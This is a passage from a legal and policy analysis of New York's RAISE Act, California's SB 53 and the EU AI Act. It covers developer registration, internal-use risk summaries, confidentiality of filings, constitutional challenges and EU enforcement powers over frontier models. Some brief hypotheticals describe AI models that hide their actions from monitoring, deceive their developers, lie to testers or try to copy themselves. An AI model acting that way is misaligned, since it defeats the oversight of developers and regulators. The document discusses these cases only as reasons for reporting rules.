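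Governor Kathy Hochul signed the original text on 19 December 2025, but only after legislators had agreed to replace it. New York's governors often settle disputes over a bill by signing it in return for a promise that the legislature will soon pass a "chapter amendment". This left two versions of the law in circulation, and law firms gave different effective dates. Alston & Bird gave 19 March 2026, 90 days after the signing, as the signed text provided. A&O Shearman's *New York Enacts Responsible AI Safety And Education Act* gave January 2027, the date the amendment later fixed.

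Legislators introduced the amendment on 6 January 2026, and it passed the second chamber on 11 March, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Hochul signed it on 27 March. MLex's *New York expands requirements of state's AI transparency law* (2026) identifies the signed bill as S8828, which repealed and replaced the original article. The original had formally been in force for eight days when Hochul signed the bill.

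| | Text passed in June 2025, signed on 19 December | Text signed on 27 March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Test of a developer's size | Spending on computing | Group revenues above $500 million in the preceding calendar year |
| Due by the time of deployment | Safety protocol, sent to two state authorities | Disclosure statement, filed with the state; safety framework and transparency report, both published online |
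| Ban on deploying a model with an unreasonable risk of critical harm | Yes | No |
| Regular internal-use summaries | No | Yes |
| Theft of a model's weights | Reportable if it shows an increased risk of critical harm | Reportable once it has led to death, injury or a catastrophe |
| Main recipient | Attorney General; Homeland Security and Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services |
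| Date of effect | 19 March 2026 | 1 January 2027 |

Hochul explained the changes in a memorandum she issued when she signed the bill in December. She objected that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", as quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The firm says the amendment met her concerns by aligning the Act with California's law.

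Her objection to the ban has some merit. If a model gave biologists slightly more help than a textbook, the company could not have known whether a court would later call that risk unreasonable. But courts routinely judge reasonableness in negligence cases, and the final Act still uses the word in its provision for a "reasonable" reporting schedule.

The duty to send in the protocol was more likely dropped to match California than because it was vague, since sending a document is a very specific duty. Officials lost little by this change because the final Act requires developers to publish a safety framework, though they may redact sensitive passages. Losing the ban and the broader list of incidents mattered more.

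### A register of companies

Under section 1428, a large frontier developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York without a current disclosure statement on file. New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026), the section as codified, requires the statement to give:

- the developer's identity and every name under which it does business
- the address of its headquarters and of each office in New York
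- its major owners
- three people whom officials can contact

A privately held developer must list everyone who beneficially owns 5% or more of it, or has done so in the past five years. A publicly traded developer, or one that belongs to a publicly traded group, must list only owners of 50% or more. For a subsidiary of a big technology group, that may be just the parent company.

A developer must renew its statement every two years, or sooner if the reported information changes materially or ownership of a frontier model is transferred. Suppose a private company files its first statement on 1 January 2027. In March it starts training a model with ten times the computing power used for its last one, in August its staff begin using the model, and in October the company releases it. None of this changes the information in the statement, so the company doesn't have to renew it early. If an investment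 fund buys 6% of the company in November, the company probably has to file again.

A sale is the only event in a model's life cycle that triggers a renewal. Even then, the items listed in the Act do not include the model's name, so the office might learn that the company had sold a model but not which one.

The register still has some practical value, because officials would already know whom to call if an AI agent from one of these companies broke into a hospital's network. The office must also publish a list of the developers that have filed, without their contact details, so outsiders can notice if a company with a famous model is missing. Under the EU's AI Act, nobody outside the European Commission can tell whether a provider has sent its notice.

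Developers also pay for the office. The Department of Financial Services, which regulates banks and insurers, will divide the full cost of administering the Act among them in "pro rata shares". The Act does not specify whether the shares are equal or depend on something like revenue. If the office cost $4 million a year and eight developers paid equally, each would owe $500,000. The fee is trivial for companies of this size, and together the fees could pay for more technical staff than the two positions proposed for California's Cal OES.

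The office could make the register more informative without a new law, because section 1428 also requires the statement to contain "all the information required by the office". It might ask for a list of the frontier models that a company is training. Starting a new training run could then count as a material change to the reported information, and the company would have to renew its statement. New York would in effect have its own version of the EU's notice, though with no fixed deadline. The wording favours the office, but a developer could reasonably object that the Act's list covers only names, addresses, owners and contacts, and that the legislature did not intend a registration form to cover research plans.

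### The summary and its schedule

Section 1422 contains the duty to send internal-use summaries. Its wording closely follows California's and is no more specific about what a summary must contain.

The duty differs from California's in how a company can depart from the three-month default. A company in California only has to tell Cal OES which schedule it has picked, while a company in New York has to request a schedule and get the office's agreement. If a developer wanted to report once a year, New York could refuse without going to court, and the three-month default would still apply.

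The office can therefore reject slower reporting, but it cannot demand faster reporting under section 1422. As in California, a developer can still give a model to outsiders between two summaries. If summaries were monthly, at least one would fall due before a model went to outsiders after six weeks, but the developer would have to ask for that schedule.

The veto may be more useful in bargaining. A developer might prefer to report every six months because its managers review risks on that cycle. The office could agree on condition that the developer also sends a summary within ten days of assessing any new model. The office would then receive fewer routine documents and learn about new models sooner. The Act does not rule out such a deal, but a developer satisfied with the default would have no reason to accept one.

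The New York State Senate's text of S8828 also differs from California's law on how the office may use summaries. The office may share them with other government bodies and must consider sending them to the Attorney General. However, the Act requires the office to review only incident reports, so New York, like California, could leave the summaries unread.

Starting on 1 January 2028, the office must also report annually to the governor and legislative leaders. The report must contain anonymised data on incidents and any other information the office considers relevant to the safety of frontier models. This could include how many summaries the office received and what they had in common, as long as the report does not compromise trade secrets or security.

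### The power to add duties

Section 1429 authorises the office to adopt rules to implement the Act. The office "may consider additional reporting or publication requirements" if these would help safety and transparency. Examples include providing information after a critical safety incident and sending safety frameworks directly to the office. Cal OES has no comparable general power under SB 53. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* describes parts of New York's Act as "a marked departure" from California's.

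A court would more likely read "consider" as letting the office impose new duties than as letting it only study them. No agency needs permission to study new duties, so the power would be pointless if it allowed only that. A developer could still argue for the narrower reading, and could add that a rule creating a duty does more than implement the Act.

If so, the office could fill several gaps in the Act. It could require companies to report when they begin a large training run, or when staff start to use a new model for daily work. It could also specify what a summary must contain, such as the number of trials behind each conclusion. A rule requiring companies to send their full assessments would be harder to defend, because the legislature chose to require summaries.

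Notice of a planned release would also fit the wording, since it is a form of reporting. But a rule that barred a company from releasing its model until the office replied would go beyond reporting and restrict what the company may do. Section 1429 does not mention such a power, so New York would almost certainly need new legislation for it.

No proposed rules appear in news coverage up to early December 2026. New York agencies normally have to publish a proposed rule and accept comments for at least 60 days, so a rule the office has not yet proposed cannot take effect by 1 January unless it is an emergency rule. The duties will probably begin as the statute words them.

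The Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT) is new and small. Hochul announced its first full-time employee on 21 September, according to Spangler (2026), in *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*. He is Marc Gilman, the deputy director, a technology lawyer who previously led compliance at Theta Lake, an AI security company. His background suits setting up filings and chasing late ones, but DIGIT will need people with different skills to judge whether a company has tested its model properly.

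EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reports that DIGIT opened its registration portal on 10 November and that large developers must register by 1 January. A week after the portal opened, Attorney General Letitia James announced a unit to enforce the Act and other AI safety laws. She chose Cristy Phillips, formerly a special counsel in her office, to lead the unit, which was still hiring.

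DIGIT might get outside expertise from a state research centre that Hochul announced on the day the portal opened. The centre's researchers will study whether AI systems are secure and whether people can manipulate them into producing dangerous results, according to CBS News' *Gov. Hochul establishes New York Center for AI Responsibility and Research* (2026). The RAISE Act gives the centre no role, so DIGIT would have to arrange any help with the summaries.

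### Which models have a link to New York

Under section 1425, the Act covers a frontier model only if its development, deployment or operation happens at least "in part" in New York. This limit hardly matters for released models, because a chatbot that New Yorkers can use is deployed in New York. A company could avoid that only by blocking access for the state's roughly 20 million people.

The limit matters much more for a model that a company uses only internally. If the staff who build and use the model are all in San Francisco and the servers are in Texas, it has no link to New York. The company then does not have to give DIGIT a summary about the model, however powerful it is. The company would still have to register if any of its other frontier models had a link to the state.

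If the company then gives ten programmers in its Manhattan office access to the model, the Act probably applies. A court could easily find that the model operates "in part" in New York, because the programmers give it instructions from Manhattan and let it change files on their computers there. The company could still argue that the model operates in Texas, where its calculations take place, and that only its output reaches New York. But if the programmers also help train the model, the company is developing it partly in New York, and where it operates no longer matters.

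The Act sets no minimum for "in part". Read literally, the phrase covers a model that one researcher spent a week improving from Brooklyn. A company that wanted to keep a model outside the Act would need to control where its staff log in, which is possible but easy to get wrong.

A developer abroad might publish a model's weights online, and a bank in New York might run the model on its own machines. The model would then be operating in New York, even if the developer had never dealt with anyone there. Read literally, the Act would cover the model and require the developer to register if the computing and revenue thresholds were met. Whether a New York court would have authority over the developer is a separate question that would depend on the company's own dealings with the state.

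Because the limit applies to each model separately, a developer's summary for New York may cover fewer models than its summary for California. Neither state could detect this from its own summary alone. New York could send its summary to Cal OES for comparison, since the Act allows DIGIT to share summaries with other governments. Narayan (2026), in *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*, suggests that an existing platform for financial regulators could serve as a secure channel between states.

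The Act also exempts accredited colleges and universities in New York, to the extent that they are doing academic research on AI models, and Empire AI, a state-backed consortium that provides computing power to researchers. Few universities could afford a training run of 10^26 operations, so the exemption has little effect for now.

### A proposal to expand the Act

At the end of October 2026, two months before the duties were due to begin, State Senator Andrew Gounardes and Assemblymember Jordan Wright introduced a bill to extend them. StateScoop's *New York’s RAISE Act 2.0 would expand AI oversight* (2026) reports that the bill would cover frontier model developers that have spent more than $1 billion on development over three years. The June 2025 bill also measured size by spending. This test would include a well-funded company with no product and hardly any revenue.

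Those developers would have to report every quarter on how much of their AI research is automated, including whether they use models to develop new ones faster. Under the current Act, a company can leave this out of its summaries unless it foresees that faster research could lead to a catastrophe.

Developers would also have 72 hours to report a significant increase in a model's risk or in its ability to automate research. This would address models that developers start and stop using between quarterly summaries. If testers found such an increase on the third day of internal use, the developer would have to tell DIGIT by the sixth.

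The bill would also require state-licensed examiners to check companies' safety practices and risk assessments. Ben Snyder of Encode AI, a group that supports the bill, told StateScoop that regulators now depend largely on what companies volunteer and on employees who risk their careers by speaking up. DIGIT could limit the computing that developers use for training and automated research when necessary to reduce catastrophic risk, and the Attorney General could ask a court to restrict a model's deployment in New York. These powers go beyond the ban that Hochul had removed, because the state could act before a release without relying on the company's own judgement of the risk.

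The legislative session ends with the year, so unless both chambers pass the bill in the next few weeks, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it in January, when the current Act takes effect.

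## Confidentiality and trade secrets

Only officials see most of what companies file under the three laws. Notices and Model Reports filed in the EU are confidential, as are the internal-use summaries filed in California and New York. Both states also require companies to publish safety frameworks and transparency reports, but companies may redact sensitive passages.

### Three reasons for secrecy

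The law uses the term "trade secret" more narrowly than companies, which often apply it to anything they would rather not publish. *Authority-Mediated Trade Secrecy in the AI Act* (Margoni and King, 2026) sets out the EU's test. The information must be secret, it must have commercial value because it is secret, and its holder must have taken reasonable steps to protect it. American federal law uses much the same test.

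A training method that produces the same model with half the computing power easily qualifies as a trade secret. A test result showing that a model lied to its testers is a harder case. The company would want to hide it mostly because it is embarrassing, and a rival would gain little from knowing it. The company could reply that the result would help rivals avoid the same failed approach.

Security is a separate reason for secrecy. An account of how testers got a model to help with a pathogen could guide an attacker, even if it has no commercial value. Secrecy may also encourage candour, because an engineer who doubts a safety test may be willing to put those doubts in writing for a regulator, but not if journalists and opposing lawyers could read them.

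| Reason | Example | Who should not see it | When the reason lapses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial value | A cheaper training method | Competitors | When rivals find the method themselves |
| Security | A way to get around a model's monitoring | Attackers, including hostile states | When developers have fixed the weakness, or perhaps never for weapons |
| Candour | An engineer's doubts about a test | The press, investors, opposing lawyers | Unclear, because publishing old doubts may discourage new ones |

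A confidentiality rule written for one of these reasons can also hide information that none of them justifies withholding, such as whether a company has filed anything.

### What the European Commission may reveal

Article 78, the AI Act's general rule on confidentiality, requires the Commission and everyone else involved in applying the Act to protect trade secrets, including source code (Future of Life Institute, *Article 78*). There is an exception where the EU's Trade Secrets Directive allows disclosure, for example to expose wrongdoing in the public interest. The European Commission's *Recital 167* adds other interests to protect, including national security and the effective implementation of the Act itself. The Commission can therefore keep an investigation confidential for its own purposes as well as the company's.

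Article 78 mainly limits what officials do with a document once they have it. A company can't refuse to send a notice because the compute figure in it is a trade secret. The article also lets officials request only data they strictly need, and they must delete it when they no longer need it. They may exchange confidential information with regulators outside the EU only under a confidentiality arrangement, so the AI Office could not forward a Model Report to Cal OES without one.

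An article on the Oxford Law Blogs (2025) argues that Article 78 favours companies, because they can claim a trade secret with little evidence while regulators must meet a high standard for disclosure. This affects outsiders who want to know what is in the notice more than the AI Office, which receives it in full.

Margoni and King suggest a remedy based on *CK v Dun & Bradstreet*, a case about an automated credit assessment. The EU's Court of Justice held that a company could not defeat a person's right to an explanation just by invoking trade secrets, and that an authority or court had to weigh the claim. Under Margoni and King's similar approach to the AI Act, the company would have to substantiate its claim, and an authority would decide, record its reasons and keep disclosure as full as possible. They developed the idea for the public summaries of training data that the Act requires.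 It would be harder to apply to a notice, because the credit case depended on a right of access to personal data, and nobody has a comparable personal right to see a notice.

#### The list of models with systemic risk

By early December 2026, sixteen months after the duties began, the European Commission did not appear to have published the list of systemic-risk models that Article 52(6) requires. Its page on Article 52 links to the guidelines but not to a list.

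The article does not specify when a model must enter the list. In the earlier example, the training run passes 10^25 FLOP on 15 March 2027 and the company releases the model on 4 October. The model belongs to the systemic-risk category from March, so the Commission could in principle list it 29 weeks before release. The company would object that the article protects confidential business information, including the existence of an unannounced model, since rivals could use it to guess the launch date. This argument is good but becomes very weak once the model is released, so the Commission will probably list models around the time of their release.

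A list compiled this way would give the public no advance warning. Companies that build on a model could still use it to check whether the model's provider has the stricter duties, and outsiders could ask why a well-known model was missing. The Commission could also publish the number of unreleased models it knows about, without naming them. Because there are so few developers, even that number might reveal something, but far less than a name would.

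#### Requests for documents

A 2001 regulation on public access lets anyone living in the EU ask for documents the Commission holds, including those it received from companies. The Commission must refuse if release would undermine public security. It must also refuse if release would harm commercial interests or an investigation, unless there is an overriding public interest in disclosure. If only part of a document is sensitive, it must release the rest.

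If a journalist requested the notice for a model that had been on sale for a year, the Commission would struggle to justify withholding the total compute. It would have a better case for redacting the number of parameters and training tokens, which could help a rival reconstruct the design. A Model Report would be much harder to obtain, because it describes dangerous abilities and the safeguards against them in detail.

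The Commission might not have to examine each document line by line. EU courts have let it presume that whole files are confidential in merger and state-aid cases, and it could ask for the same treatment for Model Reports. But in 2020 the Court of Justice upheld decisions by the European Medicines Agency to release study reports over the objections of two drug companies, which had not shown concretely how release would harm them. A Model Report resembles both the case files and the study reports, since it supports supervision that could lead to a fine but also contains safety studies.

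### Public records and sharing in the two states

California and New York treat incident reports in much the same way. They differ more in how they treat internal-use summaries.

| | Incident reports | Internal-use summaries |
|---|---|---|
| California: exempt from public-records requests | Yes | Yes |
| California: express power to share within government | Yes | No |
| California: covered by the annual report | Yes, in anonymised form | No |
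| New York: exempt from public-records requests | Yes | Probably, despite a wrong section number |
| New York: express power to share within government | Yes | Yes |
| New York: covered by the annual report | Yes, in anonymised form | If the office considers them relevant |

#### California

The California Public Records Act gives people a right to see most documents that state agencies hold. SB 53 exempts incident reports, reports from employees, and summaries of assessments of risk from internal use. Such an exemption normally lets an agency withhold a record but does not forbid its release. SB 53 protects the summaries further by requiring Cal OES to limit access to "only personnel with a specific need to know the information", which it could hardly do if it posted them online.

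California's constitution requires lawmakers to justify a limit on access to public records. The Legislature justified the exemption on security grounds, finding that publishing such reports could endanger the public or make it harder to respond to an incident. It did not mention trade secrets or candour in that finding. The exemption is much broader than the security reason justifies, because it covers the whole of every summary, including one that states only that the company found nothing to worry about.

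Another clause lets Cal OES or the Attorney General send incident reports and employee reports to the Legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies. It does not mention internal-use summaries. Since the same section mentions those summaries elsewhere, a court would probably infer that the Legislature did not mean to allow the same sharing of them.

Cal OES can share an incident report with the federal government more easily than an earlier summary that warned of the risk. Suppose a company files a summary describing a model that can hide its actions from the company's monitoring. A Cal OES analyst might want to ask federal specialists how serious this is, but the Act doesn't clearly authorize the analyst to show them the summary. The analyst could ask the company to send it to them, but the company could decline. If the model later deceived the company in a way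 that counted as a critical safety incident, Cal OES could send the company's incident report to the federal government the same day.

The omission may not keep every summary inside Cal OES. The need-to-know rule refers to "personnel" without specifying whose, so a lawyer in the Attorney General's office checking a summary for misleading statements might qualify. Cal OES is part of the governor's office, so some of the governor's advisers could also claim a need to know. Legislators have a weaker claim, although they created the duty and may want to know whether it works.

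Readers of the annual reports due from January 2027 will learn little about the summaries, because neither Cal OES's report on incidents nor the Attorney General's report on employees' disclosures has to cover them. Cal OES could still publish how many summaries it has received without revealing their contents.

#### New York

New York's office will have much more freedom, because New York State Senate's *Section 1422* (2026), the codified text, expressly lets it share summaries with other government bodies. California's officials must "strongly consider" the risks to trade secrets and security when they pass on incident reports, whereas New York's can choose whether to consider those risks. Access within the office is also looser, since the office decides which staff are "authorized to know the information".

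New York's rule could undo much of California's because companies will send both states nearly identical summaries. If an internal model has a link to New York, New York's office could give the summary to the federal specialists whom the Cal OES analyst wanted to consult. It could also send a copy to Cal OES, which has no clear authority to send its own summaries to New York.

A summary that New York shares with another government body remains exempt from New York's freedom-of-information law. But a copy held by a federal agency would fall under the federal Freedom of Information Act, which has its own exemption for confidential business information.

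The exemption for summaries that stay with the office appears to contain a drafting mistake. Subdivision 6 of section 1422 exempts reports on internal-use risk that companies make "pursuant to" section 1421. But section 1421 covers safety frameworks and transparency reports, and the duty to send summaries is in section 1422.

The mistake is in the enacted law. BillSponsor's *New York Senate Bill 8828* (2026) records that S8828, which Hochul signed in March, became chapter 96 of the year's laws. The codified text has the same wrong number as the Assembly's version of the bill. New York's drafters probably copied the reference from California's law, where it is correct because the duty to send summaries is in the same section as the frameworks and transparency reports. They moved the duty into the section on reporting but seem to have left the reference unchanged.

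Someone who wanted to see a summary could argue that the exemption does not cover it. New York's courts interpret exemptions from the freedom-of-information law narrowly, and an agency has to justify withholding a record. The argument would probably still fail, for several reasons:

- Section 1421 does not require anyone to file a report on internal use, so the literal reading would leave this part of the exemption with nothing to cover.
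- Under the text published by the New York State Legislature, section 1421 requires a framework that describes how the company assesses risk from internal use. A court could read "pursuant to" as referring to those assessments, and treat the summary as the report of them.
- Section 1422 requires a confidential way to submit summaries, which would make little sense if anyone could then request them.

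Even if the argument succeeded, the office could rely on the general exemptions for trade secrets and for information that could endanger lives, but it would then have to justify each refusal and might have to release the harmless parts. The legislature could remove the doubt by changing one number.

### Redacting is different from filing in confidence

Both state laws let a company redact information from the documents it must publish if the redaction is necessary to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. The company must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as those concerns permit, and keep the full text for five years.

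The company decides what to redact without needing any official's approval. The Attorney General could sue, arguing that an excessively redacted document does not comply with the law, but would first have to suspect that the missing passages were harmless to disclose. Neither statute automatically gives the state an unredacted copy of the framework, whereas signatories of the EU's Code of Practice must give one to the AI Office. New York could close this gap by adopting a rule under the New York State Senate's *Section 1429* (2026).

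The right to redact applies only to documents that a company publishes, so officials should receive internal-use summaries unredacted. But if a company leaves a worrying test out of a summary, Cal OES sees no sign of the omission, whereas readers of a public framework can see where a paragraph was deleted and why. The ban on materially misleading statements may cover serious omissions, but it can be enforced only if someone discovers them.

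### The constitutional arguments

American companies could challenge disclosure duties under the Fifth Amendment, which requires compensation when the government takes private property, or under the First Amendment, which restricts laws that force people to speak. Keeping a filing confidential largely answers the Fifth Amendment objection but not the First Amendment one.

#### Trade secrets as property

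The leading case on trade secrets as property is *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto*, which the Supreme Court decided in 1984. Monsanto had given the Environmental Protection Agency health and safety data to sell pesticides, and objected when a new law allowed the agency to disclose it. The Court accepted that trade secrets can be property, but the protection for each set of data depended on the law in force when Monsanto filed it. Between 1972 and 1978 the law guaranteed confidentiality, so disclosing data from those years could be a taking. Data filed after 1978 had no such protection, because Monsanto knew the new rules and chose to file anyway. The Court also held that the usual remedy was compensation, not an order to stop the disclosure.

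The property argument is weak against the present state laws, because a trade secret that a company shares only with a few officials remains secret. The argument would be much stronger if California decided in 2028 to publish summaries that companies had filed in 2026 under a promise of confidentiality. A legislature that wanted to publish summaries would be safer applying the rule only to future filings.

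Advance warning of disclosure might not be enough to defeat a takings claim. Monsanto received permission to sell a dangerous product in return for its data, but an AI company that must report on a model it uses only internally gets no such permission. In *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), the Supreme Court refused to treat ordinary raisin sales as a special benefit for which the government could demand property. In 2002, a federal appeals court struck down a Massachusetts law that required tobacco companies to give the state their ingredient lists for possible publication. An AI company could cite both cases, but it would first have to show that its summary contained a trade secret, and a statement that testers found no sign of sabotage probably isn't one.

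#### Compelled speech

Under *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), the government has fairly wide freedom to require businesses to disclose "purely factual and uncontroversial" information about what they sell. Compute figures and release dates fit this description well. An estimate of whether a model could cause a catastrophe involves more judgement, and a company could argue that requiring one forces it to give an opinion on a disputed question.

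The most useful precedent for companies is *NetChoice v. Bonta*, which the federal appeals court for California and neighbouring states decided in 2024. A California law required online businesses to report on whether their services might expose children to harmful content, and to give the Attorney General these reports on request. The court found that this probably violated the First Amendment, even though the reports were not for the public. Confidential filing therefore does not fully protect SB 53 from a First Amendment challenge.

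California could argue that the decision does not cover internal-use summaries. The court was concerned that businesses would have to judge and restrict lawful content, much of it written by other people, while these summaries concern what a company's own model might do, such as break into a power grid. SB 53 also requires a company to summarize only the assessments it has made, although it can hardly avoid making some because it must have a framework. The state has the better argument, but a company could still reasonably sue. New York is in a different federal circuit, so federal courts there would not have to follow the decision.

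In December 2025, xAI made both arguments in a lawsuit against a separate California statute, which requires developers to publish a summary of their training data. It argued that the law takes its trade secrets and compels it to speak. In March 2026, a federal judge declined to block the law while the case continues, and the court has not yet made a final ruling. A win for xAI, at least on the property argument, would threaten the public transparency reports more directly than the confidential summaries.

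### Does secrecy defeat the purpose?

The case against secrecy starts from the California Legislature's findings in SB 53 that public trust "would significantly benefit from access to information" about frontier AI, and that transparency can advance accountability and competition. A confidential summary does not directly serve any of these goals. Kwon and Casper point out that users, researchers, journalists and competitors all examine a released model, whereas outsiders see almost nothing of an internal one. Confidentiality therefore removes independent checks on internal models, which have the fewest to begin with. If the officials who receive a summary don't understand it, nobody else can point out what they missed.

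Defenders of secrecy argue that companies would disclose less if their summaries were made public. A company that expected its summary to appear in the newspapers could reduce it to a few careful sentences and still comply. On this view, publication would deprive officials of useful information without giving the public anything worth reading.

This is plausible but hard to test, because nobody outside the two states' offices will be able to compare the confidential summaries with public documents. Companies do publish some unflattering material voluntarily. For example, Anthropic disclosed that it had an internal model called Model 2, though it chose what to reveal and when. The Attorney General can also sue over a misleading summary even if it is confidential, so companies still have their main legal reason for caution. American aviation goes further to encourage candour. Pilots who report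 their own mistakes to a confidential programme run by NASA can avoid some penalties, and NASA publishes the reports after removing names.

Security is the strongest of the three arguments for hiding technical details, and it does not depend on guesses about how companies would behave. But it gives no reason to hide how many summaries a state has received, which companies filed them or what schedules they follow, and commercial value and candour give little reason to. The states could publish these facts without making any summary less frank, and the public would at least know whether companies were filing.

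Aggregate figures could go somewhat further, for example by giving the share of summaries that involved outside evaluators. New York's annual report could include such figures from 2028. The small number of companies is a problem, though. If eight developers file and one reports that a model tried to copy itself, readers will soon try to guess which developer it was, and they may blame the wrong one.

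A state could reveal more by delaying publication. *Artificial Intelligence between Transparency and Secrecy*, by Spina Alì and Yu, proposes borrowing from how the pharmaceutical sector handles the conflict between disclosure and confidentiality. The European Medicines Agency publishes clinical reports, with some redactions, after it has decided on a drug. A state could similarly publish a summary a year after receiving it. AI develops quickly, so by then the information would usually have lost much of its commercial value. Some security risks would remain, so a company would need a way to keep those passages secret, preferably with an official checking its reasons. Publication after a year would also come too late for anyone who wants to object before a release.

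Cleared reviewers could work sooner. A state might let a few outside experts read the summary and the evidence behind it under a duty of secrecy, then publish only whether the evidence supports the company's conclusion. The EU already has some of the rules this would need. The Future of Life Institute's page *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026) describes rules, in force since 10 August, on appointing independent experts to evaluate models and on protecting confidential information. An EU draft from October would use a similar method for a different purpose, giving companies access to the file only through outside advisers (Rijo, 2026, *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock*).

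The main obstacle is finding independent reviewers. Many of the people who could judge whether a model might evade its monitoring work for the developers, used to, or hope to. A state could exclude anyone with a recent financial tie, but it might then have very few experts left.

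## What regulators can do after a notice

None of the three laws makes a developer wait after it files. Article 52 of the EU AI Act, in the European Commission's current text, sets a deadline for the notice but no earliest release date for the model. The California Legislature required developers to publish a transparency report "before, or concurrently with" deployment, so a company can publish the report and release the model at the same time. Internal-use summaries are due on a calendar schedule unrelated to releases. The New York State Legislature copied both rules. It also requires a company to file a disclosure statement before deploying a frontier model, but the company may deploy as soon as it has filed and paid its share of costs.

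An official who wants to delay a release therefore needs a power other than the notice requirement. The European Commission has several such powers, and the two states have almost none.

### The European Commission's powers

The European Commission can begin by requesting the documents a provider has to keep, and anything else it needs to assess whether the provider complies with the Act, according to its *Article 91* page. It does not have to suspect a breach. The request must state its purpose, the information required, the deadline and the fines for wrong or incomplete answers. The Act sets no minimum time for a reply, so the Commission could demand an urgent reply within days.

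The AI Office can also test the model itself. According to the European Commission's *Article 92* page, it may do so to check compliance if the information it has requested is insufficient. It may also test the model to investigate systemic risks at EU level, without requesting information first. In both cases, it must consult the AI Board, which represents the member states.

In July 2026 the European Commission adopted detailed rules for these evaluations in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026). The Commission can demand a model's weights, its source code and every level of access that the provider's own employees have. It can also make the provider switch off logs that would record what the evaluators do. PPC Land's *EU draft reveals how Brussels will probe and fine AI model providers* (2026) reports that AI & Partners, a Dutch business association, objected to employee-level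 access in the March draft, arguing that the standard would vary from provider to provider and that companies had no way to contest the terms before complying. The final rules still allow such access, but require it to be appropriate to the evaluation's objectives.

Article 93 lets the Commission request measures. According to the European Commission's *Article 93* page, it may ask a provider to:

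- comply with the duties that apply to all general-purpose models, such as keeping technical documentation
- reduce a risk, if an Article 92 evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern" of a systemic risk at EU level
- restrict the model's availability, withdraw it or recall it

Any such request must be "necessary and appropriate", but only the request to reduce a risk expressly depends on an evaluation. Read literally, the article lets the Commission request a recall on less evidence than it needs to request a better filter. A court would probably demand strong evidence for a recall anyway, because EU law requires measures to be proportionate. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) describes information requests, evaluations and measures as steps designed to escalate in sequence, and the Commission will probably follow that sequence when it has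 time.

A provider that ignores an Article 93 request risks a fine. Before making a request, the AI Office may hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider. If the provider offers to reduce a systemic risk, the Commission can make the offer binding. With a cooperative provider, this process could be much faster than an evaluation.

#### Urgent orders

The July rules also give the Commission the closest thing to a power to stop a release in any of the three regimes. Article 5(3) lets it order urgent interim measures, "including preventing a general-purpose AI model from being made available on the market". The Commission must show a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act covers, and must make a prima facie finding, based on a first examination of the evidence, that the provider has infringed the Act. It does not have to evaluate the model or open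 formal proceedings first. By contrast, a provider gets at least 21 days to answer the Commission's preliminary findings before it can be fined.

The Commission's power to order interim measures against model providers might not survive a challenge in court. The AI Act lets the Commission adopt detailed arrangements for evaluations and for proceedings that may end in a fine, but it does not mention interim measures against these providers. By contrast, legislators wrote such a power over online platforms into the Digital Services Act itself. A provider could argue that the Commission has given itself a power that legislators withheld. The Commission could reply that Article 93 already lets it restrict a model, and that the July rules only add a procedure for emergencies. The wording weakens that reply, because Article 93 refers to requests and the July rules refer to orders.

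The Act sets no deadlines for the Commission, so the times in this table are rough estimates.

| Power | What the Commission must show | Likely time |
|---|---|---|
| Request information (Article 91) | It needs the information to assess compliance | Days to weeks |
| Evaluate the model (Article 92) | Requested information is insufficient, or it is investigating a systemic risk | Several weeks to months |
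| Request that the provider reduce a risk (Article 93) | Its evaluation raised serious and substantiated concern | Days to weeks after the evaluation |
| Request restriction, withdrawal or recall (Article 93) | The measure is necessary and appropriate | Weeks to months, less in an emergency |
| Order interim measures (July rules, Article 5(3)) | Urgency, a risk of serious damage and a prima facie infringement | Days to weeks |

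Evaluations are slow mainly because somebody has to design and run the tests. The Commission can save time by appointing members of the scientific panel without a selection procedure. Even with the developer's cooperation, METR had three weeks with GPT-5 before its launch. The AI Office also has only a few dozen people for this work.

#### Alerts from the scientific panel

The scientific panel can prompt the Commission to act by sending a qualified alert, but the panel cannot restrict a model itself. Article 90 requires the panel to describe the facts and give its reasons. The Commission may then use its powers after informing the Board, but it is not required to act.

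The panel has 60 members, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). The panel's rules, published on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, require at least a simple majority for an alert. If that means a majority of all members, 31 experts would have to agree, which could take longer than an emergency allows. The panel may be more useful earlier, because under Article 91 it can ask the Commission to request information from a provider on its behalf, and so look into a model still in training.

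### Whether the powers apply before release

Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the Commission can evaluate models before release. This is probably right, but it is not explicit in Articles 91 to 93.

A company could object that it is not yet the provider of a model it has not released, or that Article 2(8) exempts its work as development before release.

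Both objections would also defeat the duty to send a notice, which plainly covers unreleased models. It would be odd if the Commission could learn that a model was coming but could not ask about it. A company that already sells another general-purpose model in the EU, as the leading developers do, is also clearly a provider. It could still argue that the powers cover only the model on sale.

Powers to withdraw or recall a model are poorly suited to one that has not been released, because there is nothing to take back. A request to restrict its availability makes more sense, and an interim order to keep it off the market makes the most sense. Acting before release is especially important when the company plans to publish the model's weights, because a recall would come too late.

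The Commission's remarks suggest that it takes a broad view of its power to get access to models. In spring 2026, Anthropic had given Claude Mythos Preview only to selected partners and was under pressure to let EU institutions examine it. IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model* quotes Thomas Regnier, a Commission spokesman, as saying that once the enforcement powers began in August, the Commission would make sure it got access if needed. The remark does not settle how the law applies to a model kept entirely inside a company, because Anthropic had already shared Mythos with partners.

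### How the Commission has used its powers

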